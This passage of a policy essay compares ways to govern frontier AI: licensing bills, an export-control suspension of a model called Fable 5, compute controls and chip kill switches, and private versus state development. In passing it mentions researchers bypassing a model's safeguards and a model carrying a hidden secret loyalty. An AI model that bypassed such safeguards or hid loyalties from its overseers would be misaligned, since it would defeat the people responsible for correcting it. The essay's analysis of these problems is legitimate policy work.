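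OpenAI published its own plan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), on the day Trump signed the order. The plan would require evaluation of the most capable models before public release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department, would do the evaluations once it had enough staff and expertise. CAISI could recommend changes but could not approve or block a release. The developer would decide whether to release the model, then publish the findings and its response. This is a retreat from what Altman told the Senate in 2023.

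OpenAI has a fair point that a new institution should not take on more than it can handle. But under its plan, if CAISI missed its deadline because it lacked staff or computers, the developer could release the model without penalty. An administration that disliked the evaluations could then end them by understaffing CAISI. The main pressure on a developer would be the publication of CAISI's findings, which officials would have to allow. Gizmodo reported in *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the government carried out the June order.

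Two days after the order, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. It would give CAISI $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029 and block state laws on the development of AI models for three years, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). Large developers would have to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, report serious incidents and hire outside auditors. The draft would require licences for the auditors but not for the developers.

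In July the sponsors introduced the frontier part as a separate bill, the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It comes closer to licensing because a large developer could not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current statement on file at the Commerce Department. But the statement covers only the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, so the company could file it without revealing anything about the model.

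The second provision is stronger. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning a present or impending risk of harm above the same casualty and damage thresholds as in the bill Anthropic promoted in October. The secretary would have to explain the finding in writing, apply any relevant testing methods the department had published, and state the conditions for lifting the order. The order would take effect as soon as the company received it, though this bill includes ways to set it aside.

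This is roughly licensing in reverse, because the model is legal until the government shows that it is dangerous. That protects companies from arbitrary refusals, but the government must recognize the danger in time. A slow loss of control, with no single alarming moment, might never look imminent. The definition also excludes the federal government's own lawful activities. The bill went to two House committees on 23 July and will have to be reintroduced if it doesn't become law before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

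### Disclosure in the states, permission in China

California and New York regulate frontier developers without requiring them to get a license. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Both make large developers publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and report on each new frontier model when they release it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the two laws, which differ mostly in the details. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident in California and 72 hours in New York. Fines reach $1 million per violation in California and $3 million for repeat violations in New York. New York also requires large developers to keep the state informed about who owns them.

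These laws make it harder for a company to hide a known danger, and a regulator could later build on the reports. But a developer could still release a dangerous model if it described the model honestly. The Great American AI Act draft would probably override much of both laws, because it targets rules that specifically govern how companies develop models.

China has required permission for some public AI services since August 2023, when its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect. A company whose service could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China. In practice, it can't open a chatbot to the public until the regulator accepts the filing. A product built on a model that someone else has already filed goes through a simpler registration.

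The Chinese system shows that a government can license AI services without halting development. The regulator had accepted about 300 filings by the end of 2024. The system is much weaker evidence that licensing can prevent catastrophes. Much of the assessment concerns political content, since the measures require services to uphold "core socialist values", and an official can check fairly quickly whether a chatbot refuses a list of forbidden questions. The measures also don't apply to a model that a company uses only internally, however capable it is.

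| Rule or proposal | What the developer must do before release | Can officials block the release? |
|---|---|---|
| *Certified Safe* | Get permission to train, then satisfy a list of safety requirements | Yes; they can also forbid training or order a recall |
| June executive order | Nothing, but it may offer up to 30 days' access | No |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Let CAISI evaluate the model, unless CAISI is late | No |
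| FRONTIER Act | File ownership details; publish a risk framework and a report on the model | Only if they find an imminent catastrophic risk |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Publish a risk framework and a report on the model | No |
| China's measures | Pass a security assessment and file with the regulator | Yes, if the service is for the public |

### The Fable 5 suspension

The administration forced a frontier model off the market ten days after issuing an order that disclaimed any power to license such models. The disclaimer covered only the order's section on frontier models, and another clause left agencies' existing legal powers unchanged. The Commerce Department used one of those powers, its control over exports, against Anthropic (Kahn, 2026).

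Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday, 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. In the weeks before the launch, American officials, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organizations had spent thousands of hours in total helping Anthropic test Fable 5's safeguards.

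The directive reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, 12 June. It barred every foreign national from both models, including those in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. American export rules can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner as an export, even within the United States. To comply, Anthropic shut both models down for everyone.

Because the letter was vague, most of what is known about the government's reasons comes from other sources. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the directive followed a report in which Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, writing for Reuters, reported that Washington also worried that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere might misuse advanced models. After the controls ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government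 had been working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026), a phrase that could mean almost anything.

Anthropic objected that the flaw was narrow and that other public models could already do what it exposed. It doubted that any developer could make safeguards impossible to bypass, and argued that applying the same standard to every developer would stop nearly all new frontier releases. Its later tests found that several weaker models, including some from competitors, matched what Fable 5 had done in the Amazon report. Anthropic was testing its own product and had a strong commercial reason to make the flaw look small, but its argument about the standard doesn't depend on those tests. If a single narrow bypass is enough to withdraw a model, officials can choose to withdraw any model.

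The government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organizations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June. Fable 5 came back the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also interrupted more harmless programming work. The company had also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, faster warnings about misuse, and staff and compute for joint research. According to Anthropic, researchers at CAISI, which is part of the department that had issued the directive, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

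The administration therefore got much of what a licensing agency would want, including more testing before release, without a licensing law. OpenAI was affected as well as Anthropic. DW reported that the government asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. Such a request is voluntary in name only when the company has just seen a competitor lose its best product overnight.

In its protest, Anthropic had endorsed a legal power to block releases, so long as the process was "grounded in technical facts", and on 30 June it asked for rules that applied equally to all frontier developers. A licensing law might not have prevented the dispute, since the flaw came to light after thousands of hours of testing, and a regulator would probably have approved the launch. But it would have mattered three days later, when the commerce secretary, under the FRONTIER Act for instance, would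 have needed a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk. That finding would have been hard to support if Anthropic was right about the weaker models.

But a new law would help only if the government had to use it. Unless Congress limited the commerce secretary's power over exports, an official who couldn't justify an emergency order could send another letter like the one in June.

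## The case for state control of computing power

Fable 5 came off the market because Anthropic obeyed the June letter. State control of computing power would depend much less on a company's cooperation. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of specialized chips running for weeks or months, so a government that decides who gets the chips also decides who can train one.

An agency that controlled computing power would mostly have to count chips, which is much easier than judging whether a model is safe. It could also act before a model is trained, because a developer has to obtain the chips first. Governments would rather regulate dangerous abilities directly, but according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, people often learn what a model can do only after someone has trained it.

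Chips are also hard to hide and hard to make. A cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws well over 100 megawatts including cooling, which an electricity company will notice. Nvidia designs most of the leading chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing their circuits. Even the nuclear supply chain is less concentrated. Each of the dual-use goods that nuclear exporters jointly control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas many steps in the AI supply chain have between one and three.

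### From counting chips to switching them off

The weakest form of control is a duty to report large training runs and large clusters. Reports alone don't let officials stop anything, but officials learn where the chips are, which every stronger measure requires. A registry could go further by giving each advanced chip a unique number and recording its owner, with random audits to catch missing chips.

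Export controls forbid selling advanced chips, or the machines that make them, to certain countries without a licence. They don't affect domestic developers, and a buyer in a permitted country can secretly resell the chips.

Location checks could reveal such a sale. A trusted server sends the chip a signal, the chip signs its reply with a secret key, and the server times the exchange. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that answers within a thousandth of a second must be within about 150 kilometres of the server. A smuggler can delay the reply to make the chip look farther away but can't make it look closer.

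Nvidia has started to move in this direction. On 30 November 2026 it announced that "neoclouds" outside the United States, newer cloud companies that rent out AI chips, would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, as Martin (2026) reported in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. It gave no start date. The software already covers more than 100,000 chips and infers their location from server data and signal delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). CSET puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or mainland China, but not which of two neighbouring data centres has it.

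A government could also license large data centres on condition that their owners report how much customers use them. To check the reports, an auditor could send cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't answer in time may be busy with an unreported training run. The auditor would learn nothing about the work itself. Owners who refused these terms would get no more chips.

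If the government owns a computing cluster, it can refuse a training run there without going to court. In October 2025 the US Energy Department announced Solstice, a planned system of 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips at Argonne National Laboratory. A system of that size could train a serious model, but owning it would give the government no power over other chips. State control would also require keeping private developers from building comparable clusters, perhaps through the reading of the Defense Production Act that Hastings-Woodhouse describes.

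The strongest control is a remote switch in the chip. The chip could stop when it received a signed order, or it could need a new digital permit every few weeks and stop when the permit ran out. Permits are harder to evade, because a smuggler can block an incoming order but can't forge a permit. But if the agency issuing permits lost its keys, or closed for a month in a budget dispute, every chip that relied on its permits could shut down. Nvidia said in August 2025 that its chips had no kill switch and shouldn't have one, because it would help hackers.

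Engineers can split the key so that no single official controls the switch. Sastry and colleagues suggest requiring several parties' consent before a risky training run, much as some nuclear weapons need codes from more than one person, and a treaty could give some of the keys to other governments. Suppose any three of five keyholders must agree. If stopping the chips requires their agreement, three reluctant keyholders can let a dangerous run continue. If they must agree to renew the permits, the same three can shut down an industry by doing nothing. The better rule depends on whether one is more worried about an accident or about keyholders abusing their power.

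### Where to set a threshold

Rules of this kind need to specify how large a training run must be before they apply. A regulator can estimate the size from the number of active parameters and the number of training tokens. A token is a word or part of a word, and active parameters are the weights that the model uses to process any one token. Processing a token takes about two operations per active parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. This gives:

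training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Suppose the law forbids training runs above 10^27 FLOP, and a developer wants to train a model with 2 trillion active parameters on 80 trillion tokens:

6 × (2 × 10^12) × (80 × 10^12) = 9.6 × 10^26 FLOP

The training run would be barely legal. It would use nearly fifty times as much compute as GPT-4, which took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. An H100 performs roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training, so the run would take about nine months on 100,000 of them.

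Now suppose researchers find methods that reach the same capability with a quarter of the compute, and later cut the compute to a quarter again.

| Efficiency | Compute for the same capability | Time on 100,000 H100s | Over 10^26 FLOP? |
|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 9.6 × 10^26 FLOP | About 9 months | Yes |
| 4 times better | 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP | About 10 weeks | Yes |
| 16 times better | 6 × 10^25 FLOP | About 17 days | No |

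After the first improvement, the limit is still 10^27 FLOP, but a developer who used all of it could build a model that would once have taken 4 × 10^27. To keep the rule as strict as before, the regulator would have to cut the limit to 2.5 × 10^26. After the second improvement, the original model would need too little compute to trigger even a reporting rule set at 10^26.

The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of language model performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, it would fall to a quarter in about sixteen months, which is less time than Congress often takes to pass a law.

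It isn't obvious whether the threshold should rise or fall. *Domestic frontier AI regulation* expects it to rise, so that it only affects a few of the largest systems. That keeps the burden small, but last year's frontier capabilities then spread to developers nobody is monitoring. A limit meant to block a fixed level of danger would have to fall, which would bring in smaller companies and eventually universities. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* concedes that large algorithmic improvements would make its proposals "much less motivating".

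One reply is to measure "effective compute", which counts better methods as if they were extra chips. Hastings-Woodhouse considers it a better proxy for capability. In 2025, OpenAI's safety framework called for new tests each time effective compute doubled, Anthropic's each time it quadrupled, and Google DeepMind's each time it grew sixfold. But only the developer knows how much its methods have improved, and it has commercial reasons to keep that secret. A regulator that relied on effective compute would again have to trust the companies' reports.

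Supporters can also reply that better algorithms help everyone, including whoever has the most chips. Limits on compute would then still determine who is at the frontier, even if they couldn't keep a particular capability out of reach for long. This seems right, but it means chip control mostly delays access to a capability, and its value depends on what people do during the delay.

### What the United States has done

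In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. A year later President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required companies that planned to train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP to notify the government, outline how they would manage the hazards and share the results of tests for dangerous capabilities. Anyone with a computing cluster capable of 10^20 operations a second, roughly 100,000 H100s, also had to report it. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the order never required companies to run particular tests. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, but California's SB 53 and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill keep the 10^26 threshold.

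Most federal action on chips since then has concerned China. The export rules had a large gap, because Chinese companies that couldn't buy chips could rent them in other countries. In mid-November 2026, Chinese AI companies were trying to rent more capacity abroad because they feared Washington would tighten the rules, according to *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026), a Reuters report in The Korea Times.

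Washington tightened its export controls on chips within days. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) summarizes a rule that took effect on 19 November. Data centres now need a licence to use advanced chips if they provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American-owned buyers.

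This rule is the closest Washington has come to licensing data centres, but the licence depends on where the customer is based, not on what it is building. An American company can still train any model it likes at home. That makes the rule poor evidence on whether chip control prevents accidents, though it shows that a government can regulate foreign data centres it doesn't own.

As of 5 December 2026, Congress was close to adding more restrictions. In July, lawmakers moved to put three chip measures into the annual defense bill, and Beijing called them a threat to global supply chains, as Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. On 3 December the chair of the Senate Banking Committee signaled support, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell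 Chip Sales to China*, describes the three measures:

- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. Washington now allows sales of the older H200 case by case.
- The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips sent abroad.
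- The MATCH Act would restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking equipment, including ASML's.

A fourth bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the Commerce Department more tools against overseas renting.

The Chip Security Act is weaker than its name suggests. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) examines the version that a House committee passed in March. That version would give the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement and let the department choose the method. One permitted method is a "periodic" audit, which a smuggler who knows the date could pass by borrowing chips for the day. Random inspections would be much harder to cheat.

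The industry has given conflicting accounts of whether anything stronger would work. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible" in March. But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing, but its announcement of 30 November fits Foster's account better than the association's.

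### What chip control could miss

A developer could try to avoid detection by spreading a training run over many sites. Google trained its Gemini Ultra model across several data centres in 2023. The following year the startup Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion parameters on about 1 trillion tokens, using machines on three continents. By the formula above, that took 6 × 10^22 FLOP, 16,000 times less than the 2-trillion-parameter example, though the gap has probably narrowed since. A rule based only on the size of each building would therefore be easy to evade. Biden's order defined a cluster as machines in a single data centre, but its separate rule for training runs counted the total computation wherever it took place. A chip registry would also help, because it would show that an owner with 5,000 chips in each of 20 places has 100,000 in total.

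Training thresholds have more trouble with abilities a model gains while running. In 2024, OpenAI showed with its o1 model that a model can solve harder problems if it works on them for longer. Running a model takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, so the 2-trillion-parameter model would use 4 × 10^19 FLOP, about one 24-millionth of its training compute, to produce ten million tokens of reasoning. No training threshold would cover that use, though a great many such runs would together use a lot of compute.

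Developers also use compute after the main stage of training, when they have the model attempt problems and reinforce what works. A law can count this compute, as SB 53 does. Running a model also takes chips, so a government could limit the total compute that a customer rents, as the November export rule seems to do. This would restrain someone who wanted to run thousands of AI researchers at once, but it wouldn't do much about a lone hacker. In March 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found that one full attempt at a simulated attack on a company's network cost about £65 (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026, *Sovereign by necessity?*). No government could ration compute tightly enough to prevent such attempts without also stopping ordinary business.

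Chips can also be smuggled after they leave the factory. In 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026) contrasts that statement with his answers on 1 December 2026. EconoTimes' *House Panels Release Huang Record, Urge Export-Control Law by Year-End* (2026) reports that he said under oath, "I don't dispute that there is smuggling". He also said that Nvidia had found no evidence against Megaspeed, the Southeast Asian cloud company at the center of the inquiry.

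The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If one developer had all 140,000 and they performed like H100s, it could train the example model in about six and a half months, or in seven weeks if better algorithms made training four times as efficient. Stockpiled chips therefore become more useful as algorithms improve. The Chip Security Act wouldn't do much about this, because the requirement Rehman quotes applies when someone exports or transfers a chip, and apparently not to chips that stay where they are.

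Supporters can answer that a stockpile of chips falls further behind the frontier each year unless its owner can add to it, because newer chips do more work for the same electricity. This is reassuring if the aim is to keep a rival from leading, but less so if the models an old stockpile can train are already dangerous.

### Power over everyone's computing

The same kinds of chips train frontier models, forecast the weather and help design drugs, so a government that can withhold them from a reckless developer can withhold them from anyone. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, two countries already control about 90% of the computing power behind frontier AI. America's allies experienced this dependence on a small scale under the Fable 5 order, when their businesses and governments lost access and had no contractual remedy. Woodward and Rogoyski advise smaller countries to secure enough control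 over computing to run models themselves. If many follow that advice, each will want chips that Washington can't switch off, and American control will weaken because of how Washington used it.

A high threshold deals with part of this objection. Hospitals and universities don't own 100,000 chips, so they wouldn't have to report anything or get a licence. But a remote switch has to be in every chip, whatever the threshold, because nobody knows at the factory which chips will end up in a frontier cluster.

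It also matters who makes the decisions. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, administers the export rules and has the technical staff. But the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November rule and directed its release, according to the Bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations called this unheard of in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The rule may be sensible, but the White House evidently didn't have to leave it to the agency. Splitting the key to a remote switch among five people would give little protection if the president could appoint and dismiss all five.

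## The case for keeping development in competing private companies

Defenders of private development want frontier models to stay with several companies that compete for customers and have a reason to watch each other. They prefer this to relying on keyholders whom one president can dismiss. The government could still regulate the companies, though defenders disagree a good deal about how much.

### Airlines, broadcasters and steel

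In June 2026, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute argued against both Senator Sanders's proposal that the government own half of each large AI company and the smaller stakes that the Trump administration was discussing. He thinks government control would slow innovation, reward political connections, weaken the United States against its rivals and threaten free speech, and he cites the history of other industries as evidence.

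On innovation, he argues that nobody knows in advance which companies and methods will succeed, so it is better to let many try. This argument fits AI well. An official who picked the country's AI developers in 2020 couldn't have picked Anthropic, which didn't exist yet.

Thierer's main example of political connections is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled airlines' routes and prices. The economist Alfred Kahn had argued in 1971 that a commission responsible for an industry's performance comes to confuse the existing companies' interests with the public's. President Carter later brought Kahn in to deal with the board, and Kahn decided that the only solution was to abolish it. But the FAA survived, and airlines have since competed on price while still needing its approval for their aircraft. The example is therefore a good argument against letting officials decide who may compete,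 but it does little to support the case against safety licensing.

Broadcasting is a better example for Thierer, because American stations are private but need a government licence. Brendan Carr, who chairs the Federal Communications Commission, has threatened to revoke licences over coverage of the Iran war and late-night hosts' remarks about Trump. He could do so because the legal standard, "the public interest", is vague. A licensing law that covered only mass-casualty risks would give officials less room to make such threats, but they could still turn to another law, as they did with Fable 5. The International Center for Law & Economics has a similar worry about public ownership, since the government would own part of the companies that shape what Americans read and believe.

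The ownership proposals came partly from the industry. Fortune reported that Altman had been privately pitching a government stake to officials, and Reuters' *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026) relayed a report that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5% of the company. In the R Street Institute's *Statement on the Trump administration's proposed stake in OpenAI*, Thierer predicts that companies partly owned by the government would court officials instead of customers, and might expect a bailout if the AI boom ended. He has also pointed to U.S. Steel, where the administration used a special stake to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. An ordinary 5% stake wouldn't carry that power, but the government is also OpenAI's regulator and a large customer, so it probably wouldn't need a formal veto to influence the company's decisions.

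Instead of ownership, Thierer recommends broad taxes and rules that apply to every industry. This reasonably answers worries about wealth, but he says very little about irreversible accidents.

### One project and one president

Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, takes the risk of catastrophe seriously but still leans against a state project. Its paper *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers what would change if all Western developers merged into one.

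A merger would eliminate the rival companies, which are best placed to expose wrongdoing. Catching a secret loyalty of the kind Cotra describes requires an understanding of how frontier models work and a reason to speak up, and a rival company has both. After a merger, nearly everyone with the expertise would work for the project.

Something like this happened when researchers at Amazon, which develops its own models, found the way around Fable 5's safeguards. But a rival can test only the models a company sells, not those it keeps for itself, where a secret loyalty would be most dangerous.

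A merger would also narrow access to advanced AI. Competing companies have to sell good models soon and cheaply or lose customers. A single project could keep its best systems for itself, which would leave everyone outside it weaker by comparison.

The third effect is a closer relationship between the project and the government. Officials have limited time, and Forethought points out that there is "only one President", who could closely follow one project but not five companies. The project would then get more of the government's other resources, and neither would be very independent of the other. Together, the three effects would make it easier for a small group to seize power.

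Careful design could reduce the danger. The project could let many companies adapt its models and compete to sell them, and the law could forbid the project to lobby or invest in the media. Forethought thinks such safeguards would be less reliable than real competitors. A company that stops selling its best model loses money to its rivals, but a project that did the same would only break a policy, which its leaders might be able to change.

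Its verdict is that centralization is "probably net bad" because of the concentration of power. The effects on the race with China and on theft seemed too unclear to settle the matter. Forethought calls the paper a rough research note and lists ways it could be wrong:

- The government might be able to secure one project but not several.
- Regulation might fail to stop several companies from racing.
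- China might be unable to speed up in response, so a merger would increase the American lead and leave more time for caution.
- Somebody might design a single project with convincing protections against a coup.
- The danger from AI itself might be large enough to outweigh the danger from concentrated power.

The last of these probably matters most. Forethought puts the chance of doom from misaligned AI (systems that pursue goals their developers didn't intend) below 10%, and says this is lower than many estimates. A reader who thinks the chance is 50% could accept everything in the paper about power and still want a merger if it made that outcome much less likely.

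The paper also concludes that how well either arrangement is done matters more than the number of projects. But doing either one well depends on the same government, and an administration too careless to run one project well would probably regulate five companies badly too.

Some people think the argument is pointless because rising costs will force a merger anyway. Forethought replies that higher costs lead to fewer projects, but not necessarily to just one. Suppose training a model costs $50 billion and the market for it is worth $120 billion. Two companies that split the market evenly would each take in $60 billion and make a profit.

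### Bostrom's open global investment

The Cato Institute's *AI Should Answer to Users, Not Washington* suggests that if the worry is that too few people will get rich from AI, the government could encourage wider private ownership. The philosopher Nick Bostrom turns a similar idea into a full plan in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025). He proposes that private corporations with shareholders all over the world develop AGI under the laws of the country where they are based. He describes this as close to the existing system, and says he offers it for comparison with other plans rather than out of firm conviction.

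In his main example, anyone in the world can buy shares in the company. Foreign governments, including America's rivals, can also buy them, perhaps up to 20% per country. The company could reserve its shares with extra votes for citizens of countries that accept a common framework for responsible AI. The host government sets safety standards, can block a product, and can halt development until the company meets them.

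The host government would also promise not to seize the company, tax away its profits or force foreigners to sell their shares. To make the promise believable, the company could put data centres and intellectual property in other countries. It could also split the keys to a remote switch among foreign governments, so that enough of them together could shut down its American data centres if the US government broke the promise.

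Bostrom expects wide ownership to protect the company as well. Politicians and rich people who own shares would have a personal reason to oppose a seizure, and a rival country that expected a share of the profits might race a little less hard. He doesn't claim this would persuade China to give up its own projects.

Bostrom's plan doesn't require competition. He takes no side on whether there should be one corporation or many. In the version with one, the government might help it buy its competitors or deny them chips. That version would lose the rivals that Forethought values, so only the version with many companies fully fits the case for competition.

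### Who would get the money

Bostrom uses the Gini coefficient to test the common assumption that state ownership would be fairer than private ownership. The coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, when everyone owns the same amount, to 1, when one person owns everything. It is calculated from a curve that shows the share of the total owned by the poorest 10% of people, then the poorest 20%, and so on. If B is the area under the curve, the coefficient is 1 − 2B.

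Suppose the United States nationalizes AGI and every American gets an equal share. Americans are 4.2% of the world's people, so the curve stays at zero for the first 95.8% and then rises in a straight line to 1. The area under it is a thin triangle:

B = ½ × 0.042 × 1 = 0.021

Gini = 1 − 2 × 0.021 = 1 − 0.042 ≈ 0.96

Bostrom estimates that the Gini coefficient for world stock ownership is 0.90 to 0.92. Standard databases don't have this figure, so he starts from the coefficient for all wealth, 0.889, and raises it because shares are more concentrated than wealth overall. In the United States, for example, the richest 1% own about 35% of all wealth but 54% of publicly traded shares.

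| Who owns the project | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|
| Americans, in equal shares | 0.96 |
| The world's shareholders, as Bostrom estimates | 0.90 to 0.92 |
| Americans and EU citizens, in equal shares | About 0.90 |
| Everyone on Earth, in equal shares | 0 |

On this measure, private ownership is slightly more equal than American state ownership. But the result depends on one country owning the project. The European Union has about 450 million people, and it and the United States together have nearly 10% of the world's population. If the two shared a project equally, the coefficient would be about 0.90, which matches the best case for the stock market.

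The comparison also assumes that an AI company's shareholders resemble the world's shareholders, though founders and early investors usually own large stakes. But Bostrom notes that governments would tax the profits and spend the money on people who own no shares, and that competition would pass some of the gains to customers. He also admits that it is optimistic to assume equal shares for every American.

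The coefficient measures how widely the gains are spread. Bostrom also applies it to influence, which is harder to defend because owning a share doesn't always give someone a say in decisions. It doesn't measure safety or who controls the project, since one reckless person could run a project whose profits went equally to everyone on Earth.

### Haste and runaway leaders

Bostrom acknowledges that competition rewards haste and puts companies that pause for safety at a disadvantage. If this is the main danger, he says, the government could license only one corporation. That would reduce haste by giving up competition.

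Forethought would instead regulate all the companies, and adds that competition can reward safety, since companies have a reason to look for flaws in each other's models. Bostrom, replying to critics, argues that under private development the company and the government can each refuse to go ahead with a model, whereas in a state project only the government can. The company's veto is a real advantage when there is one company. When there are several, a company that refuses may lose the business to another, so safety depends mostly on the government's veto.

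The case for private companies therefore requires a government that can refuse them permission to proceed, at least for anyone who fears an accident. Forethought suggests that a central body might have to approve the training of much more capable models. Thierer opposes licensing, so he has no good answer to the problem of companies rushing.

Another difficulty is that officials won't have time to write rules if AI progress becomes very fast. Bostrom expects that they would then have to work closely with the company, perhaps with government representatives inside it and regular meetings with the president. This would make the company more like the government project it was supposed to replace.

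A leading company might also escape control, as Cotra fears. Forethought proposes outside oversight of how the leader trains and uses its models, and cheap public access to models nearly as good as its best. The leader might also have to sell its rivals the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. This would limit its lead, but each sale would create another copy that thieves could steal. The government would have to impose the rule before the leader became strong enough to ignore it.

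### Shareholders are not voters

Every adult citizen gets one vote in an election, but a shareholder gets as many votes as he can afford, and most people can't afford any. Bostrom replies that a poor person in another country would have even less say over an American state project, and that governments and charities could buy shares on behalf of the poor. This is a fair reply for foreigners, but Americans without shares would have some say over a state project because they can vote for the president.

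Even shareholders may have no real say. When Anthropic filed to go public on 26 October 2026, it offered the public one vote per share, but *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei and six other people would together hold 50.1% of the voting power. A separate trust would elect most of the board, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). Ahead of the IPO, *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power For Founders Ahead of IPO* (Reuters, 2026) relayed a report that Amodei owned only about 2% of the company.

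This arrangement is far from the one Bostrom hopes for, in which votes as well as profits are widely spread, but it might be safer. Anthropic will probably lose billions of dollars in its first years as a public company and have to ask investors for patience, according to The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026). Shareholders with real power could lose that patience and demand a faster release. Founders who can outvote them can be careful despite that pressure, but the same control also lets them be reckless.

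Another objection, which *Open Global Investment* (Algon, 2025) attributes to the cryptographer Wei Dai, is that the plan would let founders and early investors make fortunes by increasing the risk of extinction. Bostrom answers that they followed the rules of the time and that governments shouldn't confiscate their gains afterwards. He would accept higher taxes, such as an extra 10% on incomes above $1 trillion. Higher taxes might satisfy someone who dislikes inequality, but Dai objects to the incentives, and a founder who expects to keep most of a trillion dollars still has a very strong reason to hurry.

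### Would a government keep its promise?

Governments break promises when enough is at stake. Britain helped build the atomic bomb under a wartime agreement that cooperation would continue after the war, but in 1946 Congress cut off British access to the technology. Bostrom uses this example to argue that foreigners should trust shares more than treaties. Congress can override a treaty with a later law, but foreign shareholders have a constitutional right to compensation and can sue for it in American courts.

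He also mentions the Black Hills of South Dakota, which the United States took from the Sioux in 1876–77 despite a treaty. The Supreme Court awarded $100 million in compensation in 1980, but the Sioux have refused it because they want the land. The case is also a warning for his own plan. Shareholders might get their money back under the Constitution, but a country that bought shares to have some influence over AGI would have lost that influence.

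Courts sometimes stop the government, but they can be slow. In August 2026 a federal court ruled that the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk was unlawful retaliation, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026). The ruling came about six months after the dispute began, and a government that had seized a company during very fast progress could do a lot in that time.

According to Algon, Bostrom also replies that investors still buy American bonds in large amounts, so they evidently expect the country to keep its financial commitments. But bond interest is an ordinary expense. A promise to leave the world's most powerful technology in private hands would be much harder to keep, especially for a president who thought the company was about to lose control of it.

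The physical protections might work better than the legal ones, but they would also make the company harder to regulate. Bostrom suggests that a company could keep model weights abroad so that Washington couldn't seize everything. If one of those models turned out to be dangerous, an American shutdown order might reach only the copies in the United States, and Washington would have to ask other governments to deal with the rest.

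## The case for international custody

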